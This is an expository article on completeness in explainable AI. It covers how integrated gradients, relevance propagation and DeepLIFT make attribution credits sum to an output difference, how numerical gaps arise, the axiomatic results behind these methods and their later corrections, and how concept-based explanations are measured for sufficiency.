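# Completeness in feature attribution and concept-based explanations

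## Two meanings of completeness

In explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people, the completeness of an explanation has two technical meanings. Some explanations divide the credit for a model's output among the parts of its input, such as the pixels of a photograph. They are complete when the credits add up to the difference between that output and the model's output for a chosen reference input. Other explanations describe a model through concepts, which are properties of inputs that people recognise, such as stripes or wheels. A set of concepts is complete when the concepts alone carry enough information to recover the model's predictions.

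The sum property is called attribution completeness, and the sufficiency property concept completeness. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) defines both and calls the sufficiency property model completeness. Papers in both lines of work often use only the word "completeness", so readers have to tell from context which property it refers to.

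### Models, activations and gradients

Explanation methods treat a model as a function that maps a list of numbers, the input, to a single number, the output. An image classifier, for example, takes the brightness values of a photograph's pixels and computes a score for each class, so an analyst picks one class to explain and treats its score as the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026) set up the problem this way in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They assume nothing about how the model computes its output, so it may be a deep network or an ensemble of decision trees. Classifiers usually compute a raw score (a logit) for each class and then convert the logits into probabilities, and an explanation of a logit must account for a different total than an explanation of a probability.

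A neural network computes its output in stages, or layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers that an input produces at an intermediate layer are the network's internal activations. The fifth convolutional block of VGG-16, an image network, produces 25,088 of them, 512 for each of 49 overlapping squares of the image. An analyst can split the network at any layer into two functions, one from the input to the activations and one from the activations to the output, and concept explanations depend on this split.

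The gradient of the output with respect to one input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. It does not measure how much the input contributed to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars of the predicted 115,000 and the second contributes 10,000. The paper misprints the last figure as 1,000, an error that a check for attribution completeness would catch, because 105,000 and 1,000 do not add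 up to 115,000.

### Credits that add up

An attribution is a number that an explanation method assigns to one part of an input as its share of the credit for the output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attributions relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of whatever the analyst wants to credit. They argue that people who blame a cause for an outcome implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. For object recognition, they use a black image as the baseline.

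Take a classifier that gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "zebra" and gives a black image of the same size a score of 0.1. The output difference, the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, is 0.8. Now suppose an attribution method credits the animal's flank with 0.5, its head with 0.2 and the grass behind it with 0.1. These credits sum to 0.8, so the attribution is complete. For a model F, an input x with n parts, a baseline x′ and attributions a₁ to aₙ, the condition is

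a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′).

If the credits had summed to 0.77, the completeness gap would have been 0.03. A credit can be negative when part of the image lowers the score. Credits of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2 satisfy completeness, and so do credits of 0.8, 0 and 0, because both sets sum to 0.8. Completeness fixes only the sum of the credits, and the method determines how that sum is divided among the parts.

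The total also depends on the baseline. An analyst can use a collection of baselines, in which case the credits must add up to the output minus the average output over the collection (*Integrated Gradient Correlation*, 2024). Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, likewise start from the model's average output, which is the prediction one would make without knowing any of the input's features. If the zebra score averages 0.3 over a collection of photographs, the credits for the same photograph, which scores 0.9, must add up to 0.6 instead of 0.8. Both totals are valid answers to different questions, so the claim that an attribution is complete is ambiguous unless the baseline is specified.

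Attribution completeness is an axiom, a property that researchers require an explanation method to have for every model and every input. Sarpong and Commey stress that a claim that a method satisfies an axiom is a theorem about the method, whereas a claim about its performance on a benchmark is a hypothesis about that dataset. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. They prove that, under mild conditions on the model's smoothness, its attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. A computer can only approximate the accumulation, so the attributions from an actual run may not sum exactly to this difference. Since the exact attributions do, any remaining gap comes from the calculation.

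The same paper describes the axiom only as a sanity check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". According to the paper, the axiom is most useful when someone uses the model's numeric output rather than just its top label. The paper's example is a model that estimates insurance premiums from an applicant's credit features. If the estimate is 400 dollars above the baseline, the applicant can reasonably expect the itemised reasons to add up to 400 dollars.

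Attribution completeness is also called efficiency (in cooperative game theory and cost sharing), local accuracy (in Lundberg and Lee), summation-to-delta (in work on the attribution method DeepLIFT) and conservation (in work on layer-wise relevance propagation, such as *What is relevant in a text document?*). Conservation is slightly different because relevance propagation passes the whole output back through the layers and keeps the sum constant at each one. The credits therefore add up to the output itself, which equals the output difference only when the baseline's output is zero.

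### Concepts that suffice

Pixel credits are hard to interpret even when they add up, because they concern only one image. A bright patch on an ear does not show whether the classifier relies on ears in general. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed looking for human concepts in the network's internal activations. To find "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things (30 pictures from a search engine were enough in some of their experiments) and a set of random photographs, then records the network's activations for both sets at one layer. A linear classifier learns a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The concept vector is perpendicular to that boundary and points to the striped side. A new photograph's concept activation is a number for how strongly its own activations point along the vector.

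Kim and colleagues used the vectors to test relevance. They moved the activations of zebra photographs slightly in the "striped" direction and measured the fraction of photographs for which the zebra score rose. A high fraction is evidence that stripes matter to the classifier, but it doesn't show what else matters. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that an analyst could have ten concepts that all do well on this test and still be far from understanding the predictions, because the list might lack the concept that affects the predictions most.

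Yeh and colleagues measure sufficiency directly. The analyst cuts the network at a layer and gives the last layers only the concept activations. Since those layers expect a full list of activations, a decoder, which is a small trained network in their experiments, first converts the few concept activations into a list of the right length. The last layers then run unchanged, and the analyst counts the correct answers on a validation set of labelled examples kept for testing. Suppose the classifier labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly with its full activations. If it labels 88 correctly from the concept activations alone, the concepts contain nearly everything the last layers need for the task. If it labels only 15 correctly, the classifier is using something that the concepts leave out. The completeness score rescales this accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and matching the full model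 scores 1.

Authors differ on what counts as "right". Yeh and colleagues compare the answers with the true labels, so concepts that exactly reproduce the original classifier's mistake on a photograph add nothing to the score. Kůr and colleagues instead measure how closely the best possible readout of the concepts can match the model's original outputs, including its mistakes. Their measure is closer to the phrase "recover the model's predictions", but the accuracy measure is easier to interpret, and the two will often give similar results for an accurate classifier. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) describes even the accuracy-based score in terms of decoding the model's prediction, so the distinction is easy to miss.

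Sufficiency is a property of the whole set of concepts. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, show this with a model that reads a row of on-off switches, each set by an independent fair coin flip, and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are on. With one concept for each switch, the full set scores 1. Removing any one concept drops the score to 0, because the missing switch is equally likely to be on or off, so the output can only be guessed. Real classifiers rarely depend this heavily on every concept, but the example shows that the completeness score is not the percentage of concepts found, since nine concepts out of ten would score 0.

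### An identity for one input, an average over many

Attribution completeness is an exact identity for one input. It holds if the credits sum to the difference between the model's output at that input and its output at the baseline. Concept completeness is an average measured over a dataset, and it comes in degrees. Its value depends on the examples, the layer where the analyst splits the network and how well the decoder is trained. A set of concepts that recovers 88 of 90 answers may still lose the answer for a particular photograph.

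Neither property implies the other. A rule that credits each of three concepts with a third of the output difference gives credits that add up for every input, even if the concepts have no bearing on the model. Conversely, credits for a complete set of concepts may not add up. Suppose a model multiplies two concept activations, each either 0 or 1. The concepts are complete because they are the model's entire input. Occlusion credits each concept with the fall in output when that concept is set to zero. If both concepts equal 1, setting either to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a credit of 1. The credits sum to 2, but the output difference is only 1.

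Kůr and colleagues give two conditions that together ensure both properties. The first is that the decoder rebuilds the original activations exactly. The last layers then receive the same input as before, so the output is unchanged and the concepts are complete. The second is that the output is an affine function of the concept activations, which means a weighted sum of them plus a constant. Occlusion and the other two rules they study then credit each concept with its activation times its weight. These credits add up to the output minus the constant, and the constant is the output when every concept activation is set to zero. The multiplying model above meets the first condition but not the second. Kůr and colleagues note that even when both conditions hold, whether the concepts mean anything to a person requires separate evaluation.

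The sum check for an attribution takes moments, and a gap indicates a coarse approximation, the wrong baseline, or a method that never satisfied the axiom. Checking the completeness of concepts takes more work because it requires a trained decoder and examples not used in training.

The other group has to judge an explanation that somebody else has called complete. It includes reviewers, auditors, and engineers deciding whether to act on the explanation. Sarpong and Commey hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist of what a study should report alongside its attributions. To judge a claim of attribution completeness, these readers need at least the baseline, the output explained (logit or probability), and the size of the gap. To judge a claim of concept completeness, they need the layer, the decoder, the dataset, and whether the decoder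 was scored on agreement with the true labels or with the model.

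## Computing integrated gradients and checking the total

The gradient of a model's output can be zero for a feature that accounts for the whole prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has one input and one ReLU, a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network computes f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for every larger x. The output is 1 higher at an input of 2 than at the baseline of 0. But the gradient at 2 is 0, so a method that uses this gradient to assign credit gives x no credit.

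They ruled out this failure with an axiom called Sensitivity(a). If an input and its baseline differ in a single feature, and the model's outputs for the two differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. Under a second axiom, Sensitivity(b), any feature that the output does not depend on must receive an attribution of zero. Gradients violate Sensitivity(a) in practice as well as in the toy network. A classifier's score levels off once a photograph contains enough evidence for a class, so gradients near the photograph may highlight irrelevant pixels.

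### The formula and why its credits add up

Integrated gradients avoid the flat spot by looking at the whole line between baseline and input. For feature i the attribution is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature travels. For f, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. The distance is 2, so the credit is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the output difference.

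The general proof takes two steps. Write g(α) for the model's output at the point α of the way along the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). When α grows, every feature moves at once, feature i at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the chain rule gives the rate at which the output changes:

g′(α) = (x₁ − x′₁) ∂F/∂x₁ + … + (xₙ − x′ₙ) ∂F/∂xₙ.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into g(1) − g(0), the output difference. Each term on the right becomes the credit of one feature, so the credits sum to the output difference. Sensitivity(a) follows because, when the input differs from the baseline in only one feature, every other feature's integral is multiplied by 0 and that one feature gets the whole difference.

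When the credits add up to the correct total, an analyst can sum them over groups of features and read each sum as a share of that total. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. They found that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one molecule's score and all other pairs −3%, which leaves 57% for the features of single atoms.

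The step from g′ back to g needs some conditions on the model. Sundararajan and colleagues required it to be continuous and to have a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak. The Cantor staircase, for example, is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Their corrected theorem requires the model to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and to have a gradient at almost every point of the line used. Common deep networks are Lipschitz continuous.

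The integral that defines integrated gradients does not always exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of F = max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The function has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, and the straight line from baseline to input lies entirely on that kink, so the integral is undefined. Software still returns an answer. If the code computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and follows the usual convention that the slope of a ReLU at 0 is 0, x₂ gets a credit of 1 and x₁ gets 0. Computing it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ reverses the credits, and both answers pass the sum check.

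Near such a kink, a small change in the input can also change the credits sharply. At (1, 0.99) the maximum depends only on x₁ all along the line, so x₁ gets all the credit, whereas at (0.99, 1) x₂ gets it all, though the output is 1 in both cases. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove that for networks with ReLU or max units there may be no bound on how fast the credits change with the input. They derive such a bound for models whose gradient varies smoothly.

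### The integral on a computer

A program replaces the integral with an average over m points. In the 2017 recipe these are the right-hand ends of m equal steps:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × [sum over k = 1, …, m of ∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)].

With five steps on f, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4, the credit is 0.8 and the completeness gap is 0.2. With 101 steps, 50 points lie before the kink, so the credit is 2 × 50/101 = 0.990 and the gap is 0.010. The model, input and baseline are the same in both runs, so the gap shrinks only because the average is more accurate.

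This holds in general. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), a paper on neural networks that work on graphs, contains a short proof that the completeness gap of an m-step sum equals the error of the numerical integral. In a correctly coded run, the gap comes only from this error and rounding, so a small gap is no evidence that the baseline was sensible or that the model has learned anything worth explaining.

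Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system because that network is highly nonlinear. They advise developers to always compare the summed credits with the output difference and to use more steps when the two don't match. For f, 21 steps are enough to bring the gap just under 5%.

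Accuracy depends on where the points are placed as well as how many there are. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) compares sampling at the start of each step with sampling in the middle. Both need one gradient per step, but for sufficiently smooth models and paths the midpoint version converges faster, and its error falls to about a quarter each time the number of steps doubles. This rate is not guaranteed for networks with kinks. On f, four midpoints happen to give exactly 1 because the kink is halfway along the line, while sampling at the right-hand end of each of the four steps gives 0.5.

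The check is weaker with more than one feature, because errors in different credits can cancel. Take the model f(x₁) − f(x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2). The output difference is 0 and the exact credits are 1 and −1. Five steps give 0.8 and −0.8, which also sum to 0, so the gap is zero even though each credit is off by a fifth.

Some recent papers therefore test the credits separately from the total. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting graph-based models of the Earth system, reports both the gap, as a percentage of the output difference, and the correlation between the credits from m steps and those from 2m. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides the output difference among 16,384 routes through a network and uses a 512-step run as its reference. Over 1,012 images, the gap was already below 1% of the output difference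 at 8 steps, the smallest count tested. The list of top-ranked routes took more steps to settle, and at 64 steps it overlapped the reference list by more than 0.9 on the vast majority of images. Stopping as soon as the gap was small could have produced a different set of top routes.

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report their completeness gap in unusual detail in *Causal Integrated Gradients*. Their method is for data in which some features cause others, such as a regulatory protein that switches on a gene. Plain integrated gradients may credit the gene, because the model reads its activity directly, so their method passes part of that credit to the regulator. For each example, they compute the completeness delta, which is the summed credits minus the output difference. To express the gap as a percentage, they sum the absolute deltas over a batch of examples and divide by the summed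 absolute output differences. They avoid percentages for single examples because an output difference near zero can make the percentage very large. For example, a delta of 0.003 with an output difference of 0.001 would give 300%.

At 100 steps on synthetic data, the causal version of integrated gradients from Michiels and colleagues had a relative gap between 0.14% and 0.20%, and doubling the steps roughly halved it. The gap for plain integrated gradients was below a ten-millionth because the synthetic model is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere and even a single step is exact apart from rounding error. The causal version's gap is larger because it needs an extra numerical derivative. On real gene-expression data from cells stimulated with interferon, a signalling protein, the median absolute gap was 0.0675 for the causal version and 0.0033 for the plain one. Michiels and colleagues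 give no percentages there because near-zero differences in output are common, and without the scale of the output a reader can't tell whether 0.0675 is large. They argue that residuals of this size are unlikely to affect their results, which depend only on how the credits rank the genes. That is plausible, but the ranking depends on the error in each gene's credit, which can't be determined from the total.

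The number of points can also vary between references, with more used where they are needed. *XU-RS* (2026), which attributes a measure of a language model's uncertainty to the words of the prompt, used 512 points for 123 of its references and 2,048 for the other five. The total was 73,216 gradient evaluations, 27.9% of the number needed to use 2,048 points for every reference. Nobody ran that uniform version, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

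### Every path gives a complete attribution

The completeness proof also works for any reasonably smooth curve γ from the baseline to the input, with γᵢ′(α), the rate at which feature i changes along the curve, replacing the constant xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The same two steps give the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues call the methods defined this way path methods, and integrated gradients is the one that uses a straight line.

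Lerma and Lucas use a picture to show how much the credits can vary while still satisfying completeness. Let F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), and draw the path inside the unit square. The credit of x₁ is the area under the path, and the credit of x₂ is the area above it. The square's area is 1, which equals the output difference, so the two credits always sum to 1. The diagonal gives each feature ½. A path along the bottom edge and then up the right side gives x₁ nothing and x₂ everything, while a path up the left side and then along the top does the reverse. Occlusion, which is not a path method, gave this same model credits that summed to 2.

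*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) lets the path depend on the model in order to reduce noise in the attributions. Michiels and colleagues keep the points on a straight line but regroup each feature's contribution among the features that cause it. They prove that their attributions sum to the output difference even if the analyst supplies the wrong causal graph or the fitted cause-and-effect relations match the data poorly. An analyst therefore can't detect either error by checking the total.

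Uneven weighting, however, generally breaks completeness. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) examines methods that multiply the gradient at each point of the line by a weight. If the first half of the line gets a weight of 2 and the second half a weight of 0, the weights average to 1, but the credit for f is 2, twice the output difference.

Aumann and Shapley proposed in 1974 what amounts to integrated gradients with a baseline of zero demand. Their method addresses cost sharing, a problem in economics about how several parties should split the cost of a joint project, given a function that returns the cost for any set of demands. It scales all demands up together from zero and charges each party its demand times the average marginal cost along the way. If two towns need 1 and 3 units of water and the plant costs the square of the total, the bill is 16. The marginal cost rises steadily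 from 0 to 8, averaging 4 per unit, so the towns pay 4 and 12.

### What singles out the straight line

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues gave two reasons to prefer integrated gradients to other complete methods. First, citing a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman, they claimed that path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy completeness, Sensitivity(b), linearity, and implementation invariance (two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions). Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Second, they claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, meaning that two features get equal credit if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. The corner paths on x₁x₂ violate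 this because the feature that moves last gets all the credit.

Lundstrom and colleagues found that Friedman's theorem, which is about costs, does not cover neural networks. It assumes that the function is smooth, starts at zero and never falls when a demand grows, and that no party receives a negative share. A network's output can fall when a feature rises, and negative credits are normal. Lundstrom and colleagues also had to define "path methods". Friedman's theorem covers averages over many paths as well as single paths, but only monotone ones, on which no feature reverses direction.

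With those differences, the 2017 claim is false, as a small counterexample shows. For F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), a path can raise x₂ to 1, then raise x₁ to 1, then lower x₂ back to 0. The first step changes nothing because x₁ is 0, the second raises the output by 1, and the third lowers it by 1. The credits are therefore (1, −1), which sum to the output difference of 0. Attribution along this path satisfies all four axioms, but no average of monotone paths gives these credits, because a monotone path never produces a negative credit here.

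Lundstrom and colleagues note that completeness implies Sensitivity(a) only for monotone paths, a restriction missing from the 2017 paper's remark on the subject. The same detour gives a counterexample with F = x₁(1 − x₂). Only x₁ differs between baseline and input, and the output goes from 0 to 1. But along the detour the output stays at 0 until the last leg, when x₂ comes back down, so x₂ gets a credit of 1 and x₁ gets 0.

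They repaired the first claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may receive negative credit if the output never falls along any monotone path from baseline to input. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, Sensitivity(b) and this axiom are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The proof reduces the general case to Friedman's. A smooth model has bounded slopes within a bounded region, so adding a steep enough linear function makes it non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity allows the linear function to be subtracted. The result extends to networks with ReLU and max units as long as the paths do not run along the kinks. It is an open question whether the methods that satisfy the original four axioms are exactly the averages over all paths, including non-monotone ones.

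The claim that only the straight-line path preserves symmetry also needed repair. Lerma and Lucas observed that the symmetry axiom does not apply to two features whose baseline values differ or whose input values differ. They built a path that is straight when the axiom applies and bends when it doesn't. They call this path artificial and see no reason to use it, but it preserves symmetry, so the straight line is not the only path that does. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restore uniqueness by adding affine scale invariance, which requires the credits to stay the same when a feature is converted to another scale, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the model is adjusted to match. If every feature differs from its baseline, an analyst can rescale the features so that the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones. Symmetry then applies to every pair of features, and only the straight-line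 path remains.

They also give three other routes to the same method, which differ in what they take for granted.

| Starting from | Conditions that only integrated gradients meet |
|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Symmetry; affine scale invariance |
| All attribution methods | Completeness; linearity; non-decreasing positivity; affine scale invariance; proportionality |
| All attribution methods, for smooth models | Completeness; linearity; Sensitivity(b); symmetric monotonicity |
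| All attribution methods, for smooth models | A fixed rule for products of powers; continuity under polynomial approximation |

Proportionality requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's credit is proportional to its value, as in the towns' water bill. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one model's slope in a feature is at least as large, everywhere between baseline and input, as another model's slope in some other feature, the first feature's credit per unit of change must be at least as large. The function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with a baseline of zero and an input of (2, 2), illustrates the rule for powers. Integrated gradients give x₁ a share of 100/101, since it appears 100 times in a product of 101 factors. The Shapley value, which averages over all orders of switching features one at a time from baseline to input, gives each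 feature half.

Neither split is wrong. In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues discuss min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), where integrated gradients credit only x₁, the smaller feature, and the Shapley value credits both features equally. They concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective". Under the repaired theorems, that preference becomes a choice among axioms. Symmetry and indifference to units are easy to accept, but proportionality is harder, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining a model. They think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, partly because no cost-sharing method has every desirable property.

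A method can also fall outside the scope of these theorems by design. The causal version of integrated gradients violates Sensitivity(b), since a regulator that the model does not use may still get credit through the gene it controls. Using a path that depends on the model generally breaks linearity, because the path for a sum of two models may differ from the path for either one.

### Credit from the flat part of the line

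Integrated gradients add up gradients over the whole line, including stretches where the output hardly changes. The flat half of f contributes nothing because the gradient there is exactly 0, but in image classifiers the nearly flat stretch still contributes. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, cut the line at the first point where the logit had covered 90% of its total rise and computed credits for each part separately. Completeness applies to each part, so the credits from the left part sum to 90% of the output difference and those from the right part sum to 10%.

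The experiment used 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three networks, with a zero baseline and 200 steps. On average, the logit reached the 90% mark after 28% of the line in Inception-v3, and after 38% and 49% in the other two networks. The flat stretch after that point supplied a tenth of the total but most of the attribution, measured by the length of the vector of credits, which ignores signs. On average, this vector was 2.5 times as long for the flat stretch as for the part before it in Inception-v3, 1.8 times in ResNet-50 and 1.7 times in VGG-19. With the cut at 99%, it was still longer for the later part in two of the three networks.

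This is possible because a model's output can stay constant along the line even when it changes with individual features. The model 10(x₁ − x₂) stays at 0 from (0, 0) to (1, 1), yet its credits are 10 and −10, which sum to the correct total of 0.

The two parts also highlighted different pixels. In Inception-v3 their cosine similarity was only 0.26, where 1 means the same direction. The full attribution was closer to the right part (0.88) than to the left (0.63). Miglani and colleagues then tested how well each attribution ranked pixels by blanking out the highest-credited and the lowest-credited pixels and measuring the difference between the two effects on the output. A larger difference means a better ranking. The left part scored 0.284, the full attribution 0.249 and the right part 0.157. The left part also changed least when they added slight noise to the images, and both orderings held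 in all three networks.

The left part did better on both measures than the full attribution, which has the correct total, even though the left part misses a tenth of the output difference by construction. The gain is modest, and blanking out pixels makes unnatural images, a weakness of such tests that Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted. The size of the completeness gap is a good way to check whether a given integral has converged, but it is a poor guide for choosing between methods.

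All these figures come from logits. With probabilities, the gradient of the class's own logit is multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so a confident prediction can shrink the flat stretch's contribution. This effect isn't reliable, because the factor depends on the probability and the logits of the other classes also matter. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the line next to the attribution, and comparing the attribution from the left part of the line with that from the whole line when the flat stretch dominates.

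## Layer-by-layer rules: DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

Integrated gradients need many gradient evaluations for each input, and their credits add up only as accurately as the integral is approximated. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT need only one backward pass. They start with the score at the output, divide it among the units of the layer below, then divide each unit's share among the units below it, and so on down to the input. If every layer passes down exactly the amount it receives, the input credits add up to the starting total.

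### Where relevance leaks

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They call the share of the output that a unit holds its relevance, and they require the relevances in every layer to have the same sum:

F(x) = … = [sum over layer l + 1] = [sum over layer l] = … = [sum over the input].

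This requirement, called conservation, involves no baseline input. Bach and colleagues assume that a classifier score of 0 means maximal uncertainty, so positive credit is evidence for the class and negative credit is evidence against it. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, they first subtract 0.5 from the output.

Conservation alone allows absurd credits, as Bach and colleagues warn. Suppose one input of a linear model adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 2, so the output is 1. Dividing the output in proportion to the absolute sizes gives credits of 0.6 and 0.4. These sum to 1, but they count the second input as evidence for the class even though it lowered the output. A correct total also doesn't show that the credits depend on what the network learned. Researchers test this by randomising the network's weights and checking whether the credits change.

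The basic LRP rule uses signed contributions instead. Unit j receives the activation xᵢ of each unit i below it, multiplied by a weight wᵢⱼ. It adds a bias bⱼ, a constant learned in training, and applies an activation function such as ReLU to the total zⱼ. Its relevance Rⱼ then passes down as

share of unit i = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ.

A unit that feeds several others adds up the shares it gets from each. The rule only divides a given Rⱼ, so the activation function does not appear in it.

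The shares sum to Rⱼ × (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), which differs from Rⱼ whenever the bias is not zero. For example, suppose a unit has a relevance of 1, input contributions of 3 and −1, and a bias of −1. Its total is 1, so the inputs get 3 and −1, which sum to 2. The remaining −1 belongs to the bias, which is not part of the input. Bach and colleagues suggest dividing this remainder among the unit's inputs if necessary.

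Small totals cause a different problem, because dividing by them makes the credits very large. With contributions of 3 and −2.9 and no bias, the total zⱼ is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 turns into credits of 30 and −29. The epsilon rule limits this by adding a small constant ε to the denominator when zⱼ is zero or positive and subtracting it when zⱼ is negative. With ε = 0.1, the credits are 15 and −14.5. They sum to only 0.5 because ε absorbs half the relevance, and a very large ε would absorb nearly all of it.

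Bach and colleagues also give a rule that keeps credits small without this leak. It divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and β times the relevance among the negative ones, where α + β = 1. With α = 2 and β = −1, the same unit passes on 2 and −1. Biases still absorb relevance with this rule.

A completeness gap in LRP is therefore the relevance that the biases and stabilisers absorbed. Unlike the gap in integrated gradients, which is numerical error, it does not shrink when the computation is more precise.

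### DeepLIFT and differences from a reference

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, avoid the bias leak by explaining differences. Their method, DeepLIFT, runs the network on the input and on a baseline, which they call the reference, and records every unit's activation both times. A bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels. If Δt is the change in a unit t between the runs, and the units x₁ to xₙ determine t, their credits must satisfy

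C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ = Δt.

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. An earlier preprint, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), requires it for any minimal set of units sufficient to compute t, so the credits must add up at every layer as well as at the input.

DeepLIFT passes credit down using multipliers. The multiplier from x to t is the credit x gets for t divided by Δx, so it resembles a gradient taken over a finite step. Multipliers also combine like gradients. To get the multiplier from an input to the output, DeepLIFT takes the product of the multipliers into and out of each unit in between, then sums these products.

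For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. An activation function y = g(x) has only one input, which must get all the credit, so the Rescale rule sets its multiplier to Δy/Δx. When Δx is close to zero, the rule uses the gradient instead.

A ReLU with a bias of −10 shows the advantage of the Rescale rule over gradient × input. Just below x = 10, gradient × input gives both x and the bias zero credit. At x = 10.1, where the output is 0.1, it gives x a credit of 10.1 and the bias a credit of −10. With a baseline of 0, Rescale gives x a credit of 0.1 at this point, and this credit grows continuously from zero as x passes 10.

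Rescale can still give no credit to a feature that matters. A network can compute min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (3, 1) with a baseline of zero, the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. The feature x₁ gets 3 from the direct term and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, and x₂ gets the whole output of 1. Yet if x₁ had stayed at 0, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 would not have changed the ReLU's output.

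The RevealCancel rule accounts for this by splitting the change in a unit's input into its positive and negative parts. It averages each part's effect on the unit's output when added alone and when added after the other part. These averages are the Shapley values of a game whose two players are the positive and negative parts. In the example, the positive part, 3, raises the ReLU's output by 3 when added alone and by 2 when added after the negative part, for an average of 2.5. The negative part, −1, has no effect when added alone and lowers the output by 1 when added after the positive part, for an average of −0.5. Since the function's output is x₁ minus the ReLU's output, x₁ gets a credit of 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and x₂ gets a credit of 0.5.

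The same sensitivity can amplify noise. For example, if a unit computes ReLU(x − 3) and receives changes of +4 and −2 from a baseline of 0, its output is 0 in both runs. Rescale therefore assigns no credit to the inputs, but RevealCancel assigns 0.5 to the positive change and −0.5 to the negative one.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested both rules on a network that recognises handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They used each method's credits to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to erase to try to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. Over 1,000 images, erasing the pixels chosen with RevealCancel shifted the network's log-odds towards the target digit more than erasing those chosen with the other backward-pass methods. Rescale did worse than RevealCancel, and integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input.

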